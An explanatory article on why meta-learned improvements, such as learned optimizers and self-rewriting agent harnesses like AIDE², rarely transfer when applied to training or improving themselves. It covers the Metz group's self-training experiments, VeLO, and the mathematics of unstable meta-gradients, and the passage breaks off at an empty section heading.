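# Why meta-learned improvements often fail to transfer to higher levels of self-optimization

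## What does it mean for an improvement to carry over to a higher level?

In meta-learning, one system improves how another system learns. It might search for a better rule for training neural networks, or a better way for a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and run software) to work. An engineer can then apply the improved method to the process that produced it, using the new training rule to train further training rules or the new coding agent to rewrite coding agents. If the gain appears again at this higher level, the system has become better at making improvements, and each round could help the next. In practice, the gain often shrinks at the higher level, or experiments cannot detect it.

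The idea is much older than the experiments. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design even better machines. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed that a learning system treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He also proposed that the system continue past "the first meta-level".

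### From gradient descent to learned optimizers

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the symbol θ stands for collectively. A loss function f(θ) measures how large the network's errors are. Training is the search for values of θ that make the loss small, and the standard method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇f(θ) holds one number per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction, then computes the gradient again:

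θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇f(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and the learning rate α sets their length. Training takes very long if α is too small, but if α is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced a refinement of gradient descent that is still in wide use. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It corrects both for having started at zero, which gives m̂ and v̂, and then changes the parameter by

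−α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where α is 0.001 by default and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels the scale of the gradient, so a parameter whose gradient is 100 at every step and a parameter whose gradient is 0.01 at every step both move by about 0.001. If the gradient flips between +1 and −1 instead, m̂ stays near zero and the parameter moves only about a twentieth as far. Adam therefore takes full steps where successive gradients agree and short ones where they conflict. Its designers worked this rule out by hand, and the same formula serves for every network.

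A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, wrote the new rule as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

where g is the network that computes the change and φ stands for that network's own parameters. They used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and can build up something like Adam's running averages. It applies the same φ to each parameter of the model separately, which keeps it small. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, got by with 197 parameters. They see no formal difference between choosing those 197 numbers and tuning Adam's learning rate. The practical difference is that random trial and error works for a handful of settings and poorly for hundreds.

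Meta-training is the search for a good φ. Its ideal target is to minimize

L(φ) = E[ f(θ*(f, φ)) ]

We compute this by using the optimizer with parameters φ to train a model on a task f, then recording the loss at the model's final parameters θ*. E is the average of that loss over many tasks from some distribution. Each example in meta-training is therefore a whole training problem, rather than an image or a sentence as in ordinary training.

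Andrychowicz and colleagues minimized the sum of the losses at every step up to a fixed horizon, rather than the final loss alone, which would have given the earlier steps no training signal. The horizon is the number of inner steps after which they judged the optimizer. Researchers choose this number, and the optimizer that looks best after 100 steps may not be the best after 100,000.

### The levels

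Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained their optimizers in a setting small enough to serve as a running example. The lowest level is a network with a single layer of 32 units, which learns to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. The learned optimizer is one level up and changes the network's parameters θ. AdamW, a hand-written variant of Adam, is at the top and changes the learned optimizer's parameters φ over 100,000 steps. The inner loop is the process that works on the actual task, here the training of the small network. The outer loop is the process that changes the inner loop's method according to how well it did, here AdamW's updates to φ.

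The rule at the top of this stack, AdamW, is hand-written. The top rule was also hand-written in 2016, when Andrychowicz and colleagues used Adam to train an optimizer meant to outperform Adam. Self-application would replace AdamW with the learned optimizer. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compare this step to a compiler that can compile itself in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020).

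The optimizer receives a different kind of gradient in the outer loop than in the inner loop. In the inner loop, a small batch of images is enough to compute a gradient. In the outer loop, the corresponding quantity is the meta-gradient, the estimated effect of a small change in φ on the result of the training run that the optimizer controls. Huang and colleagues estimate it by nudging φ in a random direction and in the opposite direction, training with both versions for a stretch of steps, and comparing the losses. An optimizer trained only on image classifiers has never received a signal of this kind.

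Agents built on language models have the same structure. Much of what such an agent can do depends on its harness, the code around the model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites this code. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits a program to raise the program's score, until the agent has spent a fixed dollar budget. The agent then receives a grade based on hidden test data, averaged over many tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads earlier versions of the research agent's code and their grades, then proposes a rewrite. The version with the best grade is edited next. The language models stay fixed throughout. The same equation describes both loops, with the agent's code replacing the program and the grade replacing the score in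 the outer loop.

| Level | Learned optimizer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The work | A small image classifier with parameters θ | A program for some research task |
| Inner loop | The learned optimizer changes θ | The research agent edits the program |
| Outer loop | AdamW changes φ | Another agent rewrites the research agent's harness |
| Self-application | A learned optimizer changes φ | The rewritten research agent does the rewriting |

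An improver is whatever proposes, tests and keeps changes to a system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, writes one round of improvement as X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾), where the improver I turns version k of the system X into version k+1. This leaves out the feedback that guides the improvement. The superscript on I allows the improver to change between rounds too, but X can get better for many rounds while I stays the same.

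Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that adding another improver above I only moves the fixed part up a level, however many improvers are added. Their design puts the agent that does the task and the agent that edits it into one program, all of which the system may rewrite.

### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer" can mean that an improvement works on new tasks, on longer or larger runs, or at the level above. Evidence of one kind of transfer is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

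Learned optimizers were originally meant to transfer to new tasks, and early results were mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on a network with 20 hidden units. It still beat the hand-written rules on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers, but it failed when they changed the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

The same 2016 optimizer, meta-trained on problems of 100 steps, kept its lead in runs of 200 steps. Recent work extends both run length and model size much further. Huang and colleagues meta-trained their best optimizer on only the tiny image classifiers, in less than seven hours on one graphics processor. It trained a language model with 124 million parameters to a lower loss than well-tuned AdamW or Muon, another hand-written rule. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was ahead. *Celo2* (2026) also reports strong results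 on language, vision and game-playing tasks after a few processor-hours of meta-training. Researchers use the term meta-generalization for performance on unfamiliar tasks, model sizes and run lengths together.

None of these results involves the level above. Upward transfer means that an improver gets better at producing improvers. This can be seen as a special case of transfer to a new task, in which case it depends on how closely that task resembles the ones the improver has already mastered. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes a coding agent that edits its own code, assumes a close resemblance because editing an agent is a coding task, so higher coding scores also indicate a greater capacity for self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues object that this argument does not extend far beyond coding. An agent that learns to write better poems need not become any better at modifying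 its own code. A similar argument can be made for learned optimizers, since training an optimizer is an optimization problem, but it has the same weakness because that problem looks little like training an image classifier.

### Ten points gained, and the improver unchanged

Even within coding, an agent can get better at solving tasks without getting better at improving agents. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a coding agent solves 50 of 100 test tasks. An outer loop edits its harness so that it always runs a program's tests before submitting the program, and the new version solves 60. The old and new versions are then each given the outer loop's job, with 20 attempts to rewrite the same separate agent, which solves 40 tasks. Each version's best rewrite solves 44. The edit did not make the agent better at improving other agents, because running tests catches careless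 errors in a program but does little to explain why an agent fails or which change to its harness would help.

The comparison is valid only if both versions rewrite the same agent. If each version had rewritten itself instead, the old one might have gone from 50 to 54 and the new one from 60 to 64. The new version's successor would be 10 points stronger, and scores would rise from generation to generation, even though each round of rewriting still added 4 points. A version could also be better at improving agents but worse at the tasks. If it solved only 52 tasks but could lift the 40-point agent to 48, an outer loop that selects by task score would discard it in favour of the version that solves 60.

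Definitions of recursive self-improvement therefore require more than a rising score. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without the process being recursive. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, adopt a formal test in which the updated improvement procedure must produce a better system, as measured across tasks, than the previous procedure did from the same starting system and experience and under the same budget. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses the term "positive recursive gain" for cases where a system helps build its successor, and the successor then needs less work for the next improvement of similar size or achieves a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement here means a sequence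 of such gains, in which each system helps make a successor that is itself better at making successors.

Progress can be fast without meeting this demanding definition. Sunehag observes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable advance takes more work, if the resources going into the search grow quickly enough.

AIDE² provides real numbers to set beside the invented ones. Over eight days, its outer loop accepted seven rewrites of the research agent, whose grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks. Srikanth and colleagues then put an improved agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had previously run it. Each did three runs from the same starting agent, and the final grades averaged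 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. AIDE² rightly calls the comparison inconclusive, since three runs each could miss a modest difference in either direction. Still, the conditions favoured transfer, because one of the three families of selection tasks was improving agent harnesses, which is nearly the same job as running the outer loop.

### Fixable faults or a lasting limit

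Two claims could explain why upward transfer so often fails. One is that the causes are practical problems engineers can fix: horizons that are too short, noisy meta-gradients, narrow sets of training tasks, and budgets too small to tell a better improver from a lucky one. The history of learned optimizers gives this claim some support. In 2016, changing the activation function of the network being trained was enough to make a learned optimizer fail. Ten years later, an optimizer with a few hours of meta-training can train language models, though Huang and colleagues write that hand-written rules "remain the dominant choice in practice". But this progress is on new tasks and larger runs, and it may or may not extend to higher levels of self-optimization.

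The other claim is that transfer to higher levels faces a lasting limit. Judging a program takes one test, judging an agent takes many programs, and judging an improver takes many agents, so evidence becomes scarcer and harder to collect with every level. Srikanth and colleagues lacked the budget for enough runs to settle their comparison. If the returns to a better improver also shrink from level to level, better engineering would delay the point at which self-application stops being worthwhile but would not remove it.

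If the faults are fixable, remedies that help a learned method on new tasks and longer runs should also make it better at producing improvers, and that advantage should persist when its successors produce improvers in turn. If the limit is lasting, the remedies should still help on new tasks and longer runs, but the advantage in producing improvers should stay flat or fade, even with matched budgets and enough repetitions to measure it.

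## What happened when learned optimizers trained other learned optimizers?

All known direct tests of self-application with learned optimizers come from one Google Research group, led by Luke Metz, and date from 2020 to 2022.

### A draw with Adam, for 10,000 steps

In 2020 Metz and colleagues used Adam to meta-train an optimizer on around 6,000 tasks, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. None of the tasks involved training an optimizer. The meta-trained optimizer then replaced Adam in the outer loop, where it updated the parameters of new, randomly initialized optimizers. At intervals the team used a copy of a new optimizer to train 100 models for 10,000 steps each and averaged the losses.

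For the first 10,000 outer steps, each of them one change to the new optimizer's parameters, the learned optimizer made progress about as fast as Adam. The team had picked Adam's learning rate for runs of this length, while the learned optimizer has no such setting to tune. If the run continued past 10,000 steps, the new optimizer got worse. The team had meta-trained the learned optimizer on runs that were also 10,000 steps long, and they suggest that it needed longer ones. The matching lengths support this explanation, though only a repeat with longer meta-training runs could confirm it.

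The learned optimizer also needed some hand-written help. In their Adam set-up, the team clipped every entry of each meta-gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. Without this clipping, the learned optimizer made no progress, which surprised them because they had expected its internal clipping to be enough. They had also designed the optimizer to take in both a training loss and a loss on separate validation data. Only the training loss was easy to obtain in the outer loop, so they supplied it twice.

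Matching Adam on this task is a good result for an optimizer that was trained on nothing like it, and Metz and colleagues interpret the result as "unexpectedly effective generalization". But it gives nobody a reason to replace Adam. The test also covered only one generation, in which a finished optimizer trained new ones and the new ones trained ordinary models.

### The compiler that compiles itself

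Metz and colleagues compare their result to the first time a compiler is complete enough to compile itself. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a machine can execute. Because a compiler is also a program, its developers can write it in the language it translates. They need an older compiler or some other tool to translate the first version, but after that they can use each version to build the next. Programmers call such a compiler self-hosting, and the team cites a 1962 example by Hart and Levin at MIT.

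In this comparison, Adam is the old compiler, which researchers would no longer need if learned optimizers became self-hosting. But the analogy is a poor guide to whether gains build on one another. Suppose a new compiler produces programs that run twice as fast as the old compiler's. When developers compile the new compiler with the old one, the result is correct but slow. When they compile it again with itself, it becomes twice as fast. A third compilation changes nothing, because the same source code goes through the same translation and produces the same program.

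A learned optimizer's parameters come from a search, rather than from fixed source code like a compiler's, so each search might find better or worse parameters depending on how good the trainer is. Self-application could therefore improve an optimizer in ways that self-hosting doesn't improve a compiler, but it could also make the optimizer worse with each generation, which can't happen with a correct compiler.

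### Ten random optimizers

The 2020 test still depended on Adam, which had trained the learned optimizer used as the trainer. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam. They started with ten learned optimizers whose parameters were random, and picked members of this group at random to train the others.

A selection procedure called population-based training ran on top:

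1. About every three hours, it compared two randomly picked optimizers on 100 tasks.
2. It kept the parameters of the better one, together with the trainer that was working on them.
3. Half the time, it then drew a new trainer at random from the group.
4. One time in ten, it also drew a new value for the number of inner steps behind each meta-gradient, which could be 200, 300, 400 or 800.

The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. At first the optimizers diverged or learned slowly, as expected when random rules train random rules. After several days they matched Adam run at a single fixed learning rate. Meta-training then sped up, and the optimizers eventually beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

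This is positive feedback in a real sense, because the product of the process is also what drives it. When Adam does the meta-training, the new optimizer may improve enormously, but Adam's next update is no better for it. In the 2021 system, an improved optimizer goes straight back to work as a trainer. A toy model makes the difference clear. Let q measure how good an optimizer is as a trainer, and suppose that a trainer of quality q raises the quality of whatever it trains at the rate cq. If Adam has the fixed quality a, the two cases are

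dq/dt = ca (Adam trains)

dq/dt = cq (the optimizers train one another)

An optimizer's quality rises linearly when Adam trains it, and exponentially when learned optimizers train one another. In an invented example, Adam has quality 1 and adds 1 unit a day to the optimizer it trains, while the random optimizers start at 0.01. Training one another, they need 4.6 days to reach Adam's quality and about 6.5 days to overtake an optimizer that Adam has been training from the same start. Real growth must eventually slow as better rules become harder to find. Still, Metz and colleagues report the same order of events, with a slow start followed by rapid progress once the optimizers are about as good as Adam.

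The selection procedure adds to the feedback. A winning optimizer keeps its trainer, so an optimizer that trains others well tends to end up training more of the group. Selection therefore rewards the ability to improve other optimizers, at least indirectly. An outer loop that uses only task scores, such as the one in AIDE², does not reward this ability.

However, the paper has no control run in which Adam trains the same ten optimizers under the same selection procedure, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from self-training. Training curves often start flat and then steepen even under an ordinary fixed optimizer, and selection alone would raise the quality of the group. The optimizers also started as random rules, which are terrible trainers, so there was a lot of room for a better trainer to help. Ten days of training did not show whether the loop would keep speeding up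 beyond the level of a well-tuned hand-written rule.

The comparison with tuned Adam used tasks from the same distribution as the meta-training, so it is little evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks. The team argues that the training tasks were varied enough that an optimizer good at them would also be good at training itself. The speed-up is some evidence for this, but only within this one system. *Darwin Godel Machine* similarly assumes that skill at coding tasks is also skill at editing agents.

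The process also took a lot of compute. Ten days on 500,000 cores comes to about 13,700 core-years if every core was busy throughout, compared with roughly 5,000 for the optimizer meta-trained with Adam in 2020. The two runs had different aims, so this comparison doesn't measure efficiency, but it doesn't suggest that the process saved compute either.

The top level of the system also stayed fixed. People wrote the selection procedure and chose the three-hour interval, the 100 tasks and the probabilities, and the system could not change any of them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to make this fixed part as small as possible. Their neural network modifies itself without a separate optimizer above it, and the only outside rule is to give more computing time to the versions that perform better. The network improved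 how it modifies itself while solving simple control tasks and bandit problems, in which a learner must find out which of several options gives the highest reward. These tasks are much simpler than training a general-purpose optimizer, and the network still depends on an outside rule to allocate computing time.

### VeLO as a trainer

The most thorough tests are in an appendix to *VeLO* (2022). Metz, Harrison and colleagues meta-trained a much larger learned optimizer, also called VeLO, using about 4,000 months of time on Google's TPU processors. On about half of 83 ordinary benchmark tasks, it was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. If those gains carried over to the level above, VeLO should have been excellent at training other learned optimizers.

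The team had added small optimizer-training tasks to VeLO's meta-training mix, hoping that VeLO could later train itself. In 8% of cases they also replaced a task's exact gradients with noisy estimates from random perturbations, the kind of signal an optimizer receives in the outer loop. But these tasks were far smaller than VeLO's own meta-training. Their optimizers trained simple image classifiers for 1 to 100 steps, and each meta-gradient averaged over at most eight training runs. VeLO's meta-training used runs of 200 to 200,000 steps and averaged over tens of thousands of them.

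VeLO did well overall on an extended benchmark of 109 tasks, but its developers singled out two groups of tasks on which it did badly: those with gradients estimated from random perturbations, and those that involved training a learned optimizer.

They then tested VeLO in the outer loop on problems ranging from very small ones to a repeat of VeLO's own meta-training.

| New optimizer | Set-up | Result with VeLO as the trainer |
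|---|---|---|
| Two small, simple designs | One task at a time, meta-gradients from random nudges (three tests) | Matched or beat tuned Adam in two tests, diverged in the third |
| The same two designs | One task at a time, meta-gradients from backpropagation (five tests) | Matched or beat tuned Adam in all five, but with much less stable training |
| One of the small designs | A mixture of four image datasets | Matched tuned Adam |
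| VeLO's own design | The same mixture, batches of 32 | Diverged |
| VeLO's own design | The same mixture, batches of 128 | Much more stable, but behind well-tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design | VeLO's full meta-training set-up | Diverged after 500 steps |
| The 2020 design | VeLO's full meta-training set-up | Kept improving over three days |

Backpropagation, in the second row, computes a gradient by working backwards through every step of the training run. The third row is nearly the same problem as the running example from Huang and colleagues. VeLO needed no tuning for it, whereas Adam's result depended on finding a good learning rate. On some of the single tasks, VeLO did better than the rule researchers normally use, but it did not beat an extensively tuned version of NAdamW, a hand-written relative of Adam.

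Problems began when the new optimizer had the same design as VeLO, a network that generates the parameters of many smaller networks, which in turn update the model's parameters. On the small mixture of image tasks, the first attempt diverged. The team suspected that the meta-gradients were too noisy, so they quadrupled the batch size. Averaging four times as many independent estimates halves the random error, and training did become much more stable. However, VeLO still only came close to Adam at Adam's best learning rate.

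For the largest test, the team used around 4,000 machines and repeated the set-up that had produced VeLO, but with VeLO instead of Adam training the new optimizer. The loss fell at first and then diverged. When the run ended after 1.2 days, the new optimizer had matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, but it got no further. To test whether VeLO's unusual design had caused the divergence, the team kept the set-up and switched the new optimizer to the older, simpler design from 2020. This time VeLO made steady progress for three days. The result again matched tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks but did no better, and the team calls it promising but in need of further study.

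Metz and colleagues conclude that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach" because training an optimizer was too different from the tasks in VeLO's meta-training, and because the resulting optimizers tended to become unstable. The table fits the first reason well. VeLO could train small, simple optimizers, which resembled its meta-training tasks, and it did worst on its own design, which did not.

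It is unclear, though, whether unfamiliarity or noise caused the divergence. Larger batches helped on the small mixture, where the design stayed the same. The full-scale test used batches of 20,480 tasks, whereas the paper's phase-by-phase account of VeLO's original meta-training gives batches of 40,960 to 131,072, so VeLO probably received a noisier signal than Adam had. A larger batch might have delayed or prevented the divergence, but the runs were too expensive for a careful study.

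Adam's own run also had problems. Partway through, some of the evaluation tasks began to diverge, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, doubled the batch size and carried on. Over the month they also lowered the learning rate, changed the mix of tasks and raised the maximum length of the training runs from 20,000 to 200,000 steps, a process they describe as "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". Adam therefore trained VeLO with experts watching and stepping in when something went wrong, which makes it harsh to compare that month-long run with one of little more than a day.

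Even with these allowances, very little of VeLO's advantage carried over to training other optimizers. VeLO was often more than four times as fast as tuned Adam on ordinary tasks, but it only roughly matched Adam when training small optimizers. It did somewhat worse than Adam when training its own design on easy tasks, and it could not complete that training at full scale. The advantage shrank as the optimizer being trained became more like VeLO, which is the opposite of what recursive self-improvement would require.

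One comparison across the papers, however, suggests that a better optimizer may also be better at training other optimizers. The 2020 optimizer could train new optimizers for only 10,000 steps before they got worse. Two years later VeLO, a far better optimizer on ordinary tasks, trained optimizers of the 2020 design for three days and was still making progress at the end. But the two experiments used different tasks, machines and batch sizes. Most published tests compare a learned optimizer with Adam, and none tests upward transfer directly by having a stronger and a weaker learned optimizer each train the same new one.

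### No repeat since 2022

There appears to be no published repeat of these tests from 2025 or 2026, although learned optimizers have improved a great deal since. Researchers still use hand-written rules for meta-training. Huang and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate that declines along a preset curve, and chose its starting value from three candidates. *Celo2* describes meta-training with updates made by "Adam or another outer optimizer". *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) presents an optimizer with 37,389 parameters, meta-trained on four small pairs of network and dataset. The paper tests how well this optimizer transfers to new tasks, using unfamiliar architectures that include language models, vision models and networks for graph data.

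The 2022 conclusion is therefore four years old, and it concerns an optimizer that newer ones have since surpassed. Compute requirements can no longer explain the lack of newer evidence. The 2021 experiment used half a million cores for ten days, while meta-training *Celo2* takes four and a half hours on one graphics processor. A team could now add a matched run with Adam and repeat the experiment enough times to detect a modest difference.

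Such a repeat would still be demanding. Celo2's meta-training consists of 100,000 outer steps, and the longest training runs within it have 2,000 steps, so Celo2 would have to run for 50 times as long as it did in any of them to train a successor in the same way. It has stayed stable through 50,000 steps of training an image classifier, 25 times its longest meta-training run, but the meta-gradients would be much noisier than that classifier's gradients.

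Celo2 would also depend partly on Adam. Its full version uses AdamW for parameters that do not form a matrix, such as the constant that each unit adds to its input, so a hand-written rule would train part of any successor. A simpler variant, Celo2-base, applies the learned rule to every parameter and would make for a cleaner test, though it performs somewhat worse.

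## Why is learning through a long optimization run unstable?

When VeLO failed as a trainer, training usually diverged. Two problems can cause this. First, the meta-gradient can become useless when it has to account for many inner steps, so the outer loop changes the optimizer in bad directions. Second, the optimizer can take steps that push a model's parameters further and further from any solution, even after its meta-training has ended. Both problems come from multiplying many similar factors together.

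### One factor per step

A small change in φ, the optimizer's parameters, acts at every step of the training run. Each time, it shifts the model's parameters θ a little, and that shift passes through all the later steps, which can enlarge or shrink it. The Jacobian Jₜ = ∂θₜ₊₁/∂θₜ is the matrix that describes what step t does to a small shift. The total effect of φ on the model therefore builds up as

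dθₜ₊₁/dφ = Jₜ · dθₜ/dφ + Bₜ

where Bₜ is the new shift that φ causes at step t. By the end of a run of T steps, the shift from the first step has passed through T − 1 Jacobians.

Over 100 steps, a shift that each step multiplies by 0.9 shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size. Researchers call these vanishing and exploding gradients. With many parameters, a Jacobian stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the product of the Jacobians explodes if the steps keep stretching even one direction.

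For plain gradient descent with step size a, the Jacobian is I − aHₜ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a shift unchanged, and Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) derives the meta-gradient for this case, with a as the only thing to learn. After a single step, the meta-gradient is easy to interpret. If the gradients before and after the step point the same way, a longer step would have lowered the loss further, and the meta-gradient favours a larger a. Problems arise when many steps follow one another.

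### The best step size is next to a cliff

Take a model with one parameter x and the loss (h/2)x², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ah, and after T steps

x_T = (1 − ah)ᵀ x₀

Putting this into the loss and differentiating with respect to a gives the meta-gradient:

−T h² (1 − ah)²ᵀ⁻¹ x₀²

With h = 1, x₀ = 1 and T = 100, it takes these values:

| Step size a | Factor per step | Final loss | Meta-gradient |
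|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.41 | −82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | −10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.0 | −1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 9 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

If an outer loop learns a by gradient descent, no single outer learning rate works at both a = 0.5 and a = 2.1. With a rate of 0.001, the meta-gradient at a = 0.5 is too small to change a at all. At a = 2.1 it has the right sign, but the update sends a to about −17 million, and the next training run overflows the computer's number format.

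The vanishing meta-gradient does no harm in this example, because the loss at a = 0.5 is already almost zero. It matters once the loss has more than one curvature. Add a second parameter that also starts at 1 but has a curvature of only 0.001. This shallow direction improves slowly, so it benefits from steps as large as the steep direction allows. The best step size for 100 steps is now about 1.93, and the steep direction diverges above 2. At a = 0.5, the meta-gradient is about −0.00009, which is a weak but useful signal to take larger steps. An outer loop that follows it moves towards a cliff where the meta-gradient is in the billions.

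Adam handles such a cliff better because it divides out the scale of the gradient, but a very large gradient can distort its running averages for a long time. Suppose one meta-gradient of 10¹⁰ arrives among ordinary ones of size 1. At Adam's default settings, the average of squared gradients fades by only 0.1% per step, so it would take almost 40,000 steps before the ordinary meta-gradients produced updates of normal size again. Huang and colleagues describe this effect in real meta-training, where a diverging run distorts the outer optimizer's running averages and the distortion can persist after the loss has recovered.

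### Jumps without divergence

A meta-gradient can also explode when no training run ends with a large loss. Metz and colleagues show this by learning the momentum, which controls how much of each step carries over into the next, for an optimizer that starts at w = −1.2 on a loss with two valleys, (w − 4)(w − 3)w². With low momentum, the optimizer settles in the nearer valley, at w = 0. With more momentum, it rolls through to the deeper valley near 3.5, and with still more, it swings between the two before settling. As the number of steps grows, the final loss jumps almost vertically at the momentum values where the optimizer switches valleys. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) had identified that crossing from one basin of attraction to another is enough to make gradients explode in networks that repeatedly update their own memory.

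Real networks behave similarly. In another test, Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, once with each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, and kept all the randomness fixed. The learning rates differed by at most about 1% and the runs began almost identically, but they ended with drastically different networks.

This sensitivity affects some optimizers more than others. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) varied the parameters of a learned optimizer that was training a small digit classifier. They tried ten combinations of starting point and direction and chose the most revealing one. Many other random directions gave flat, well-behaved surfaces. Along the chosen direction, the variance of the meta-gradient grew modestly with run length at some parameter values and exponentially at others. An outer loop can therefore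 make good progress for a long time before it reaches an unstable region.

One simple remedy is to judge the optimizer after fewer steps, but this introduces a bias. Another is to limit the size of the meta-gradient, which is known as clipping. Clipping prevents enormous updates, but it cannot restore a useful direction to a meta-gradient that consists mostly of noise. In an experiment from the same 2021 paper, no combination of clipping and learning rate produced a working controller for a simulated four-legged robot when training backpropagated through 400 steps of its movement.

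### Evolution strategies

A more successful remedy is to ignore the internal steps of the run and look only at how it ends. Evolution strategies do this by comparing pairs of opposite random perturbations to φ, as Huang and colleagues do in the running example. Averaging over P such pairs gives the estimate

ĝ = (1 / 2σ²P) Σ ε [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)]

where ε is the perturbation, L is the resulting loss and σ is the typical size of the perturbation in each parameter. If φ + ε does better than φ − ε, the pair moves φ towards ε, and the larger the difference, the stronger the pull. No Jacobians appear in the formula.

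This estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of L over optimizers close to φ. Smoothing replaces sudden jumps in the loss with slopes. If the loss stays between 0 and M, the slope of the smoothed loss is at most about 0.4M/σ in any direction, no matter how long the training run is. With M = 10 and σ = 0.01, the limit is 400.

Backpropagation can estimate the same smoothed gradient by averaging the exact gradients at many perturbed points, but the individual gradients may be enormous. The 2021 paper illustrates the difference with a wide bowl, (x/10)², that has a fine ripple of height 0.1 on top. If the ripple is fast enough, the local slope at x = 5 swings between −30 and +30, while the bowl's own slope there is 0.1. A slope estimated from the losses at 4.7 and 5.3 is wrong by at most 0.33, because the ripple changes each loss by at most 0.1. A faster ripple makes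 the local slopes steeper but does not increase this limit.

However, random perturbations are an inefficient way to search many dimensions. Even on a smooth, straight slope, the typical error of a gradient estimate from P pairs of perturbations is √((d + 1)/P) times the length of the true gradient, where d is the number of optimizer parameters. For an optimizer with 197 parameters, 100 pairs give an error 1.4 times as long as the gradient. Yom (2026) argues in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* that the search can be even less efficient. In high dimensions, only small perturbations avoid damaging the system, and measurement noise hides their effects. The number of measurements needed then grows with d², so 10 times as many parameters require 100 times as many measurements.

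These costs help explain why most learned optimizers are so small and why meta-training them has taken so many machines. In 2020, Metz and colleagues used 1,024 multi-core workers to average out the noise. Even so, neither Adam nor the learned optimizer that replaced it made progress in the outer loop without clipping, and the unclipped estimates were much noisier.

The quadratic example suggests one way this could happen. At a = 1.9 the true meta-gradient is tiny, but runs at 1.7 and 2.1, on either side of the cliff, give an estimated slope of over 200 million. Evolution strategies limit this error only if the loss is bounded.

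### Combining the two estimates

Metz and colleagues had used both methods together in 2019. They computed one estimate of the smoothed gradient by backpropagation, g₁, and another by evolution strategies, g₂, then weighted each by the inverse of its measured variance V:

g = (g₁/V₁ + g₂/V₂) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

If one estimate has 100 times the variance of the other, it gets about 1% of the weight. In practice the difference was much larger. The variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies early in meta-training, and about twenty orders of magnitude higher later. The formula therefore gives almost all the weight to backpropagation while it is accurate and almost none when it explodes.

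The team used this method to meta-train an optimizer with about 1,000 parameters to train small image classifiers on ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They gradually increased the number of training steps behind each meta-gradient from 50 to 10,000. On classes not used in meta-training, the optimizer was faster in real time than Adam and two other hand-written rules with tuned learning rates. A version meta-trained on validation loss also reached a lower test loss. On most of 100 held-out tasks, the optimizer beat Adam with eight tuned settings.

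The team tested the method with parts removed and found that the combined estimate was more stable and produced better optimizers than either backpropagation or evolution strategies alone. The gradual lengthening also mattered. Stretches of 10 or 100 steps led to poor optimizers, and a constant 1,000 steps led to very variable ones. Even with the full method, results still varied with the optimizer's random starting parameters. When the team added batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, to the image classifiers, the learned optimizer no longer beat the heavily tuned Adam.

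Later work mostly dropped backpropagation. Huang and colleagues use persistent evolution strategies, which estimate the meta-gradient piece by piece over a long run.

### Is the gradient a dead end?

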